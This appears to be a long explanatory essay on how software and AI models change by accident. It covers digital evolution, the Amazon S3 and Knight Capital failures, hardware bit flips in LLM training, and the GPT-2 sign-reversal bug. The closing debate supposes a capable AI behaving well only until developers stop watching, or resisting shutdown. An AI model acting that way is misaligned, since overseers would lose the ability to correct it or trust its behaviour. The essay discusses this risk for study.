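- A jump went to the nearest matching pattern instead of a fixed address, so it could still find its target after other code had moved.

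A flip also couldn't make the processor misread the instructions that followed, as one did in the Firefox crash, because all instructions had the same length. Ray acknowledged that his first experiment could not show which of these features mattered, because he had tested only one language and it had evolved. Three later languages evolved to different degrees, but he still could not tell which features were responsible.

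A later system, Avida, lets researchers set the mutation rate and compare many populations. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* reports an experiment with 180 lineages at average rates of 0.02, 0.2 and 2 mutations per program. The researchers examined the 62 lineages whose most common program could perform four specified logical tasks. Programs from populations with high mutation rates tended to tolerate further mutations better, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Population size had no direct effect.

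Programs that tolerate mutations can outcompete programs that copy themselves faster. Wilke and colleagues bred pairs of Avida programs from common ancestors, one at a low mutation rate and the other at a high rate, then made them compete. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, which re-examines the study, reports that the programs bred at high rates copied themselves more slowly but won when the mutation rate was high enough. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and researchers later extended the experiments to viruses that infect bacteria, according to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*.

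Under the threshold formula, the slower program can win if it has fewer essential bits to copy correctly. Suppose a fast program has 10,000 essential bits and a slow one has 5,000, but the fast one makes two copies in the time the slow one makes one. At an error rate of 0.0001 per bit, the fast program averages 0.74 perfect copies in the time the slow one averages 0.61. At 0.0002, the slow program wins, with 0.37 perfect copies to the fast one's 0.27.

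Populations can also evolve to make fewer errors. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes a system of neural networks that copied themselves. The networks' mutation rate fell over time, and they became more tolerant of the mutations that remained.

Some Avida programs suddenly doubled in length, which the researchers had not expected. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) traces this to a mutation that put a second copy instruction into the loop a program uses to reproduce. The loop normally copies one instruction and then checks whether it has reached the end of the program. With the mutation, it copies two instructions before each check. In a program of 15 instructions, it checks after the 14th and the 16th and so misses the end. Avida programs are circular, so the loop goes round again and stops after copying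 30 instructions.

Extra length did not always help. *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016) reports runs of up to 250,000 generations with populations of different sizes. In a very small population, chance can remove the fittest programs before they reproduce, so harmful mutations build up. Of 100 populations of ten, 47 died out after their programs grew long and accumulated so many harmful mutations that none of their offspring could reproduce. Only one of 100 populations of twenty died out, and every population of thirty or more survived.

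## Intact programs that behaved differently: Amazon S3 and Knight Capital

The viruses behaved differently because their own code had changed. A system can also go wrong when every program file is as its developers left it, because programs act on settings and on messages from other machines. In 2008, a few false messages stopped Amazon's storage service for about eight hours. In 2012, one server running out-of-date software cost the stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million.

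### False messages at Amazon S3

Amazon S3 stores files for other companies on many servers. The servers need current information about each other's condition so they can route requests around any that fail. They get it through a gossip protocol, in which each server passes information to another, which passes it on, without a central machine that keeps the master list. In a simple version, where every server that has an item passes it to one randomly chosen server per round, the item takes only about 17 rounds to reach 1,000 servers.

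According to Amazon Web Services' *Amazon S3 Availability Event* (2008), when one S3 server contacts another about a customer's request, it exchanges this information before sending the request. On 20 July 2008, many servers were spending almost all their time on the exchange, and an unusual number failed during it, so few customer requests got through.

Error rates began to rise in every S3 data centre at 8:40 a.m. Pacific time. Alarms indicated problems in several parts of the system at once. Engineers reduced the load in stages, which made no difference, and took an hour to discover that the servers were having trouble communicating with each other.

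The cause was a handful of messages in which a single bit had changed. Each message was still readable, but the information in it was false. Amazon did not publish the messages, but suppose one used 0 for a working server and 1 for a failed one. A single flip would then report a working server as failed, and the message would still look valid. A flip that made the message unreadable would probably have done less harm, because the receiving server could have rejected it.

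Amazon used MD5 checksums to protect customers' files when it received, stored and retrieved them. It did not protect the messages about the servers' condition this way, and did not explain why in its statement. Its engineers may have worried less about these messages because servers constantly replace the information, whereas a customer's damaged file may be lost for good.

A month earlier, a faulty load balancer, a device that distributes requests among servers, had corrupted some customers' files over 36 hours, Miller (2008) reports in *Amazon S3 Issues*. The problem affected customers who used MD5 to check their files. According to Data Center Knowledge, Amazon promised to look for unusual numbers of failed MD5 checks. This monitoring would not have revealed a false message between servers.

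At 10:32 a.m. the engineers decided to stop all communication between S3 servers, shut down the components that handled requests, clear the shared information and start again. Amazon Web Services says they had explored several options but doesn't say why they chose this one. The design suggests that a smaller repair would have failed, because a cleaned and restarted server would have received the false information again from the next server it contacted. The engineers could safely clear all the shared information because it described only the servers' condition, which the servers could determine again.

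The shutdown was complete by 11:05 a.m., but restoring communication took until 2:20 p.m. The European service, which had fewer servers, was back to normal by 3:10 p.m. and the American one by 4:58 p.m.

Having many servers did not protect S3 from this fault, because the servers did not vote on the information before passing it on. In *Confidence in the Cloud*, a Microsoft blog post, the engineer Pat Helland blames too little isolation between the parts, which lets corrupted data disable a backup along with the main machine. He advises engineers to put less information in each message, since anything extra can carry corruption.

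Amazon added checksums so that servers would log and reject corrupted messages. It also added alarms for unusual gossip, made a full restart faster and reduced the number of messages about failed servers. Because of this last change, I think the false messages may have been about server failures. The checksums cannot detect a bit that changes before the sending server computes them, and Amazon did not say where the bits had changed.

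### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. One of its systems, called SMARS, received customers' orders and divided each into smaller orders, which it sent to stock exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated the failure of 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out a sequence that began nine years earlier:

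1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the part of Power Peg that counted completed purchases and sales to an earlier point in SMARS. Power Peg could no longer stop when it had filled an order, but nobody retested it.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. This code was to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that determined whether the function ran.
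4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight had no rule that a second person must check, and nobody noticed.
5. On 1 August the exchange's programme opened, and orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers ran the new code. The eighth ran Power Peg.

Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the system buys them 100 at a time. It should stop after ten purchases, but without a working count it keeps buying.

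The eighth server, and later others, turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The trades covered 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. In 37 of the 154 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10%.

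Knight had received a warning before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., orders for early trading ran into the same problem, and an internal system sent staff 97 automatic emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them in the hour and a half before the market opened.

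After the market opened, senior staff saw large holdings building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. No automatic control enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS.

While the orders continued, staff tried to solve the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse, because those servers still contained the Power Peg code and the incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it.

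| Servers | What a "yes" flag started | Did it stop when the order was full? |
|---|---|---|
| All, before Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 | Power Peg | yes |
| Seven servers on 1 August, with the new code | the new function | yes |
| The eighth server on 1 August | Power Peg | no |
| The seven servers after staff removed the new code | Power Peg | no |

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first action under a rule on brokers' access to the markets (SEC, 2013).

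### Configuration drift and dormant code

The eighth server is an example of configuration drift, in which machines that should be identical come to differ without anyone noticing. A checksum of its program file would have matched every earlier record, because the file was undamaged. Knight could have found the problem by comparing the servers, because the eighth would not have shared the other seven's matching checksums.

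A single omission was enough to cause Knight's failure, but in large data centres, differences between the intended and actual settings tend to accumulate. Operators often write the intended settings in files and use a tool to apply them, a practice called infrastructure as code. *RIVA* (2026), a paper on detecting such drift with AI agents, describes several ways the actual settings can come to differ from the files. A bug may leave out a setting without producing an error message, an automatic system may change settings as demand rises, or an engineer may make an emergency repair by hand.

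Engineers also bypass the files for convenience. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) gives performance tuning as an example, based on interviews at a major cloud provider. Engineers can try a new value with one click in a control panel, but using the files means writing and deploying code for every attempt. If nobody copies the final value back into the files, they will continue to differ from the running system.

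Such a difference can remain harmless until someone relies on the files. Suppose an engineer ends an outage by manually raising a time limit from 10 seconds to 30. Six months later, a colleague applies the files again to change something else. The limit returns to 10 seconds and the outage comes back. Even without drift, a request can reach a machine configured for different work, as some requests to an AI service did in 2025.

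Power Peg was dormant code, which is code left in a program that nobody intends to use. Since nobody runs such code, developers can break it unnoticed when they change something around it. It becomes dangerous if something can still start it. Knight could have removed the danger by deleting Power Peg in 2003. It could also have given the new function its own flag, which the eighth server would probably have ignored.

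### How often configuration causes outages

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers failures in Microsoft's AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. Two researchers independently chose the main cause of each serious incident that had a detailed explanation, and they almost always agreed.

| Main cause | Share of serious incidents |
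|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as hardware and networks | 27.2% |
| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Bugs in code | 21.5% |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% |
| Operating errors | 12.7% |

Just over half of the configuration incidents involved a wrong setting, usually because of human error. Others followed an update that made one component's settings incompatible with another's. The rest involved missing settings or fixed limits that no longer suited the conditions. For example, a sudden rise in traffic can exceed a limit even though neither the program nor the setting has changed.

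The boundary between configuration and operating errors is unclear. Knight's missed server could belong to either group, because the operating errors include the use of outdated components. The two groups together account for 37.2% of the incidents. The study covers only one company, which did not allow the researchers to publish the number of incidents.

Evidence from other companies is less complete. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) examined outage reports from 2020 and found that configuration errors were the leading cause at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, especially in outages that affected several regions. However, about 46% of the events had no stated cause, and the study left out Amazon because Amazon gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu,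 Ilager and colleagues, 2026) also found that neither Amazon's nor Google's reports gave detailed causes. Microsoft's figure of about a quarter is therefore the most precise one here, but it may not hold for the whole industry.

In October 2021, a routine configuration change made all of Meta's services unreachable for six hours. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company now checks every change to code or configuration as it is introduced. A change goes to a small group of machines first. An automatic system compares their error rates and other measurements with those of unchanged machines, and usually restores the previous version if the changed machines do worse.

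Knight also introduced its code in stages, but it finished before the exchange's programme opened, so it could not see during the early stages how the servers would handle the new orders. Restoring the previous version would have been the wrong response because the old code was the faulty part, and an automatic system that did so could have repeated the staff's mistake. Restoring an old version is safe only if that version can still handle the messages and settings now in use.

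Engineers at Meta also stopped investigating warnings when checks raised too many false alarms. KL and colleagues report that better checks reduced the share of false alarms from 12.1% to 2.7% over a year. Most teams never modified the default checks, so improving the defaults did more good overall than helping individual teams write their own.

### Human error or accidental change?

A sceptic could argue that these were human errors and that no software changed itself. People left out a checksum, reused a flag and missed a server, and the programs then followed their instructions exactly. This is largely right for Knight. No program rewrote anything, and the eighth server was the only one whose code had not changed. It behaved differently because Knight had given the flag a new meaning in the code on the other servers.

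But the technician's mistake and the server's behaviour were separate events. The technician failed to copy some code, which would have had no effect without flagged orders. Nobody decided to restart Power Peg or to send millions of orders. Staff deliberately removed the new code from the other seven servers to fix the problem, but this made it worse.

If every unwanted result of a human mistake counted as an accidental change, the term would cover every bug. Power Peg's missing count was an ordinary bug that Knight's programmers introduced in 2005. The accidental change happened on 1 August 2012, when a server that had been working correctly began running a function Knight had retired nine years earlier.

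The objection is weaker for S3. The missing checksum was a human omission that let the false information spread but did not create it. Nobody at Amazon changed those bits or approved the messages.

In Amazon's October 2025 outage, automation produced the false information. The faulty system maintains DNS records, which computers use to find a service by name. It had a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the order in which separate processes act. According to Amazon Web Services, the bug produced an empty record for a major database service, and the automation failed to repair it. People had written the automation, but none of them chose to empty the record.

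These differences affect the remedy. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented Knight's losses. Amazon's staff could not have prevented a bit from flipping in a message by being more careful, so S3 needed an automatic check. The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it. If a customer had asked to buy 1,000 shares, such a control could have stopped the system once its orders exceeded that number, whether the cause was a missed server, a flipped bit or a bug.

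## Hardware errors in the training and running of large language models

A large language model's weights are part of its core code, but its developer has no correct values to check them against, because nobody knows in advance what any of these billions of numbers should be. Knight Capital, by contrast, could have checked its outgoing orders against its customers' orders.

Damaged machine code often causes a crash, as it did in Firefox, but damaged weights rarely do, because the altered bits usually still form a valid number. Developers often train models in bfloat16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Of its 65,536 possible bit patterns, only 256 stand for infinity or for "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. The rest are ordinary numbers, which the program will use without reporting an error.

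A checksum of a finished model's file can detect later damage to it. But during training, the weights are supposed to change at every step, so an earlier checksum can't show whether the latest change was correct.

### One flipped bit in a weight of 0.5

A bfloat16 number consists of one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits, in that order. If *e* and *f* are the exponent bits and the fraction bits read as whole numbers, the size of an ordinary number is (1 + *f*/128) × 2^(*e* − 127). For 0.5, *e* is 126 and *f* is 0, which gives 1 × 2^−1.

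| Bit that flips | New pattern | New value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| lowest fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | about 0.504 |
| highest fraction bit | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| sign bit | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
| lowest exponent bit | 0 01111111 0000000 | 1 |
| second-highest exponent bit | 0 00111110 0000000 | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| highest exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

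Flipping a bit in the fraction changes a number by at most half. Flipping a bit in the exponent multiplies or divides it by 2, 4, 16, 256 or more, up to 2^128 for the highest bit. Changing an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges the number, and changing it from 1 to 0 shrinks it (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *TrainSDC*). The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, so flipping it in a small weight makes that weight enormous. If the weight becomes 1.7 × 10^38 and the model then multiplies it by 2, the result is too large for the format and becomes infinity.

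### How a wrong calculation gets into the weights

Training a language model repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in some text, and the program calculates the loss, a measure of how bad the predictions were. In the backward pass, the program calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and then it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. If a defective processor miscalculates in either pass, the adjustment can be wrong, and the next step then starts from the wrong weights.

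Large models train on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), which work on different pieces of text and average their gradients. Suppose four GPUs should calculate gradients of 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for one weight, an average of 0.2. If a fault turns the last number into 1,000, the average becomes about 250, and all four GPUs use it to update the weight.

### What developers have disclosed

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 attributed six unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training to silent data corruption, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei et al., 2025). *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that these made up 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

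The most detailed figures since then come from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that ran during 35 million GPU-hours of training and identified 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. This is about one incident every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, close to Google's estimate. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, so a company that counts only interrupted jobs may miss most of the corruption.

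ByteDance's system found 12 of the incidents by checking calculations that training already does twice. To save memory, training software discards some intermediate results after the forward pass and calculates them again in the backward pass. ByteDance's system compares short fingerprints of the two versions, which should match exactly.

It also checks matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, by adding up rows. For example:

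- The rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), multiplied by the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), give (19, 22) and (43, 50). These rows add up to 41 and 93.
- The sums can also be found without the full result. The second matrix's rows add up to 11 and 15, and 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, while 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
- If a faulty GPU returns 54 instead of 50, its second row adds up to 97, and the mismatch reveals the error.

Bfloat16 rounds numbers so coarsely that the sums often disagree slightly even on healthy hardware, and Ma and colleagues could not detect faults reliably with this kind of check. Lei and colleagues made it work by adding up the more precise 32-bit values that GPUs hold before rounding. Their whole system slowed training by 0.86%.

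In one incident, a number that a GPU saved in memory during the forward pass had a flipped bit when the backward pass read it, but the error-correcting memory reported no error. The system also caught a software bug that looked like a hardware fault, in which the training program wrote outside its allocated memory.

In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that standard hardware tests missed more than 60% of such devices. Temperatures and counts of corrected memory errors did not help identify them either. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year. Zheng and colleagues attribute the late faults to ageing under heavy use. At Alibaba, by contrast, early tests caught most of the faulty processors that the company identified.

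The same researchers describe engineers who came to suspect one of these faults after starting ten training runs from the same saved weights. The loss jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and jumped again in several later ones, each time at a different step. A programming error would normally have appeared at the same step in every run. Engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist before they suspect the hardware.

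### Training on machines with real faults

Ma and colleagues studied how such faults affect a model. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 machines that had failed its tests for silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, using the same data and order of operations. Healthy machines gave exactly the same results under these conditions, so any difference had to come from the fault.

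The errors came in bursts, and most had small effects. When the researchers corrected the weights after every step to stop errors from accumulating, the gradient on the worst machine differed from the correct one by at most 5.1% of its size.

The researchers then let the errors accumulate while training new models from scratch. The loss on every faulty machine stayed almost identical to the loss on its healthy partner, but their weights drifted further apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, after which its weights quickly diverged. The weights drifted at similar rates on most machines, although some machines made errors far more often than others. The researchers concluded that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that ordinary training then widens the gap.

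Different sets of weights can work equally well. A toy model that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another gives the same output with weights of 2 and 6 as with 3 and 4. A real model has far more such sets, and even the order of the training data affects which one it ends up with.

The researchers also fine-tuned a finished model, Mistral 7B, by training it further on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models from faulty machines were about as accurate as those from the healthy one. Their individual answers differed, but no more than they did when a healthy machine received the training data in a different order. The exception was a model that scored zero on the test after its loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on one set of questions. On other machines the jump came earlier, and further training repaired the damage.

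Drift in the weights is therefore not necessarily harmful, but a developer can't tell from the loss whether it has happened. The experiment was also small compared with commercial training, since each model ran on one machine for a limited number of steps. Larger models may be more fragile. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, which also used faulty hardware, reports NaN values when training larger models and finds that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

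### Injecting faults and repeating suspect steps

Researchers can't choose where a real fault occurs, so *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) uses fault injection on a single GPU. Its tool flips a chosen bit in a number just before a matrix multiplication and restores it afterwards, so that only the result is wrong.

They first trained a model with 60 million weights for 1,000 steps. Flipping sign or fraction bits had no noticeable effect, but flipping upper exponent bits raised the loss or produced NaN values. Faults in the backward pass were much more harmful than faults in the forward pass. The loss also rose with the frequency of faults, from 4.30 without faults to 4.33 with a fault in one of every hundred steps, 4.77 with one in every ten and 7.38 with one at every step. The effect disappeared at one fault in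 every thousand steps.

Most developers use gradient clipping, a safeguard that shrinks the whole gradient if its length exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). If a fault turns the 3 into 3 million, clipping gives about (1, 0.0000013). This prevents a huge change to the first weight, but it almost erases the correct information about the second. If the length becomes infinite, clipping reduces every finite entry to zero, and the step uses no information from its data. The weights still move, because the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts them, also uses the direction of earlier steps.

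Altenbernd and colleagues then built a detector that detects sudden jumps in the size of the weight adjustments, using jumps in the gradient as an additional signal. When it finds a jump, the program repeats the step. They tested it on models of three sizes over 10,000 steps. Faults occurred about once every hundred steps, and each lasted one to five steps.

| Weights in the model | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and repeated steps |
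|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

A loss of 3.50 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 33 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.61 raises that number to 37. Healthy models had reached the faulty models' final loss 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. The detector added about 1% to the training time.

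The researchers switched the faults off while the program repeated a step, which favoured the method in one respect. They also injected faults far more often than real hardware produces them, and in the places where the faults did most harm. The results show that repeating a step can undo the damage, but they don't predict how much damage a commercial training run will suffer.

### Why errors in attention can last

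Xia and colleagues compared faults in different parts of a model. In the forward pass, faults in the queries and keys used by attention did the most lasting damage. Attention is the mechanism by which a model uses information from earlier tokens when processing the current one. The model scores each available token by comparing its key with the current token's query. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and the model mixes information from the tokens in those proportions.

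Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If a corrupted key raises the last score from 0 to 10, that token gets more than 99.9%. The model then attends almost entirely to the wrong token, but the shares still add up to 100% and the result has a normal size. A monitor that checks for abnormally large numbers will probably miss the error, and training will adjust the weights to fit it.

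In tests on two small models, these faults barely changed the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end. Faults in most other parts of the forward pass caused larger jumps that soon faded. In the backward pass, the location of the fault made little difference.

The researchers designed a separate protection for each case. Their system calculates all queries and keys twice and compares the results. Elsewhere in the forward pass, it looks for sudden changes in the size of the numbers. For the backward pass, it multiplies the loss by 2^15, which makes every gradient 32,768 times larger, and divides the gradients by the same amount before updating the weights. A bit flip is less dangerous while the gradients are scaled up. For example, a gradient of 2^−20 has the exponent bits 01101011, and flipping the fourth bit from 0 to 1 would multiply the gradient by 65,536. After scaling,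 the exponent bits are 01111010, so the same flip divides the gradient by 65,536. A gradient that is too small does much less harm than one that is too large.

On two larger models, the protection slowed training by 1.65% (Llama 3.2-1B) and 6.76% (Qwen3-0.6B). When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, unprotected training broke down completely, while protected training ended with a loss within 0.001 of the fault-free result. The size monitor caught only 17 of 48 small faults on Llama and 7 of 48 on Qwen, so many of the missed faults must have been nearly harmless.

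Xia and colleagues also tested Altenbernd and colleagues' method and measured a slowdown of 11% to 12%, compared with the figure of about 1% that its designers had reported. The two groups used different models and hardware, and each tested its own design against faults it had chosen, so neither figure is a reliable guide to the slowdown in a commercial system.

Repeating a calculation on the same chip can't expose an error that is the same every time, as was the case with Google's faulty encryption core. When Zheng and colleagues repeated suspect work on ByteDance's defective GPUs, some GPUs failed every time and others failed as rarely as once in 100 million attempts.

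### Random damage to finished models

A trained model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so a calculation error affects only the answer in progress. A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every answer until the operator loads a clean copy. Even a brief calculation error can spread through the rest of an answer, because the model computes each new token from the ones before it.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), Huang, Di and Li injected faults into three models on thirteen tasks, including mathematics and programming. Faults did more harm while the model was processing the question or generating its first token than later. In a 16-bit format, faults in a few exponent bits caused the most severe damage, consistent with the example of 0.5. The researchers suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the results before the model continues.

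Most random damage has little effect, but occasionally it ruins a model. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small model whose weights the researchers had converted to 8-bit whole numbers. In each trial, about three in every 10,000 bits in the weights flipped, or many thousands in total. Most trials left the model's predictions close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) made them very poor. The researchers found that a single flipped bit could sometimes cause such a failure. An attacker who chooses which bits to flip can generally do more damage than the same number of random flips.

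These percentages don't apply to other models. Whole numbers have no exponent, so a flip can't multiply a weight by 2^128. The result could be worse for bfloat16, which does have an exponent. Larger models are not necessarily safer either. Altenbernd and colleagues cite earlier research in which they were no more resistant to random flips.

The figures given here don't measure how often a single bit flip produces a wrong but plausible answer. Such answers are harder to count than garbled text because noticing them requires knowing the right answer. The best evidence about them comes from other kinds of random damage. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, added noise to the weights of eight models, set weights to zero, and removed neurons or whole layers. They also tested three methods developers use to make models smaller.

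Within each model, abilities failed in nearly the same order under all four kinds of random damage. The best predictor of that order was how much higher the undamaged model scored the right answer than the best wrong one. Rare facts disappeared before common ones, and the errors moved towards familiar answers. When a damaged model got a country's capital wrong, it usually named a city that appears in text more often than the correct one. A user who didn't know the capital might have no reason to doubt such an answer.

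Some of the damage is easier to notice. Models often lost the ability to follow a strict format before they lost knowledge. In one test, the model had to call a function, which means writing a precisely formatted request to another program. About 68% of the errors caused by damage were format errors, and in most of these the model had still chosen the right function and inputs. The receiving program would probably reject such a request, which would reveal the error.

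### Accuracy, refusals and goals

The studies described here measured loss, accuracy, the format of answers or the size of changes in the weights. None measured whether random faults change what a model refuses to do or what goals it pursues. A fault could make a model refuse fewer dangerous requests without lowering its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and these tests would not detect the change.

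Wang and Bagci's result suggests that, if refusals fail in the same way as factual answers, damage might first affect requests that the undamaged model only narrowly refuses or accepts. Requests that it refuses with high confidence would be more likely to still be refused. But the result covers short answers and did not extend to longer tasks, and refusals may depend on different parts of the network from factual answers.

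Researchers could use Ma and colleagues' method to test whether hardware errors during training change which requests a model refuses. They would train the same model on a faulty machine and a healthy one, then give both versions the same dangerous and harmless requests. They would also need a third version, trained on a healthy machine with the data in a different order, because ordinary variation in training may change some refusals too.

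## Programming errors that changed AI models: GPT-2 and Claude

A mistake in the training program can push a model's weights the same wrong way at every step, whereas a defective processor makes occasional errors that push them in no consistent direction. In 2019, a programming mistake at OpenAI reversed the sign of the score that GPT-2 was learning to raise. The researchers wanted cheerful text, but the model learned to write sexually explicit text.

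### How a sign error changed GPT-2

GPT-2 had learned to write by predicting text from web pages. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers adjusted it to people's preferences. In one task, GPT-2 received a short excerpt from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens. Raters compared four continuations of each excerpt and chose the most "positive and happy" one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people will like a text. They then adjusted GPT-2's weights over two million continuations to raise the scores its writing received from the reward model. Developers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

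A model that only has to raise its score may find nonsense that the reward model happens to like. In one test, GPT-2 produced "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty for straying from what the original GPT-2 would write. The full objective was

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*))

Here *x* is the excerpt, *y* is the continuation and *r* is the reward model's score. The term *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training writes *y* after *x*, and *ρ*(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the original model. The weight of the penalty is *β*. If training has made a continuation 100 times as likely, the logarithm is about 4.6, and with *β* = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46. Researchers call this the KL penalty because the average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard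 measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug, introduced during a code revision, that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Raters had instructions to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful, so the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt it was given. OpenAI called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

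The raters could not correct the model by rating accurately. If their new ratings went into the reward model during training, as in some of the experiments, each low rating for explicit text increased the reversed reward for it. The researchers slept through the training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line, so that any rater could halt a run.

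### Why the text stayed fluent

Suppose *β* is 0.1 and the model could learn to write one of three kinds of text. Cheerful text scores 2 and has a logarithm of 2, so its penalty is 0.2. Explicit text scores −3 and has a penalty of 1. Gibberish scores 0, but the original model would almost never write it, so its penalty is 6. The table gives each kind's total under every combination of signs.

| Objective | Cheerful | Explicit | Gibberish | What the model learns to write |
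|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* − penalty (intended) | 1.8 | −4 | −6 | cheerful text |
| −*r* − penalty | −2.2 | 2 | −6 | explicit text |
| *r* + penalty | 2.2 | −2 | 6 | gibberish |
| −*r* + penalty | −1.8 | 4 | 6 | gibberish |

Ziegler and colleagues write that the model was still held close to natural language, which fits only the second row, so the penalty must have ended up with its normal effect. Read literally, the rest of OpenAI's account matches the last row instead, in which both signs are wrong and the model learns gibberish.

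One explanation is that the bug reversed the penalty twice. It may have changed the minus sign before the penalty to a plus, giving *r* + penalty, and then reversed the whole sum, giving −*r* − penalty. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video by a creator known as Writer, describes a double reversal like this but calls it only plausible, because OpenAI never released the exact details.

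The program's automatic adjustment of *β* can't explain the fluency. In the sentiment experiments, it raised *β* when the model had strayed too far and lowered it when the model had strayed too little. Each adjustment was at most 2%, so *β* never became negative. If the penalty had worked in reverse, raising *β* would have pushed the model to stray further.

The adjustment aimed for an average logarithm of 10. At that average, a model could produce nothing but one kind of text, as long as the original produced it in at least about one in 22,000 continuations (*e*^10). A model could therefore produce only explicit text without differing more from the original than the researchers had planned.

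### Could a sign error reverse an AI's goal?

The incident started a debate about whether a similar mistake could turn a well-designed AI's goal into its opposite. People who worry about this point out that the danger grows as designers get better at describing what people want. The opposite of a goal that describes human wishes badly is probably just another arbitrary goal, but the opposite of an accurate one is a precise description of what people most want to avoid. A more capable system than GPT-2 might also do serious harm before anyone checked it, or behave well until its developers stopped watching.

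The usual reply is that most sign errors ruin training. A system that learns from scratch with a reversed score generally learns nothing useful, and its developers notice. It would also behave badly while still too weak to hide it or resist being switched off. Developers watch the KL divergence during training, and a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*.

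This reply is convincing for errors that produce gibberish, but less so for the one at OpenAI. GPT-2 could already write when it began training on the reversed score. Developers still train a model on large amounts of text before they adjust its behaviour. They also commonly add a KL penalty, partly to keep the text fluent, according to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025). If a sign error leaves that penalty intact, the model stays fluent and its KL divergence looks normal.

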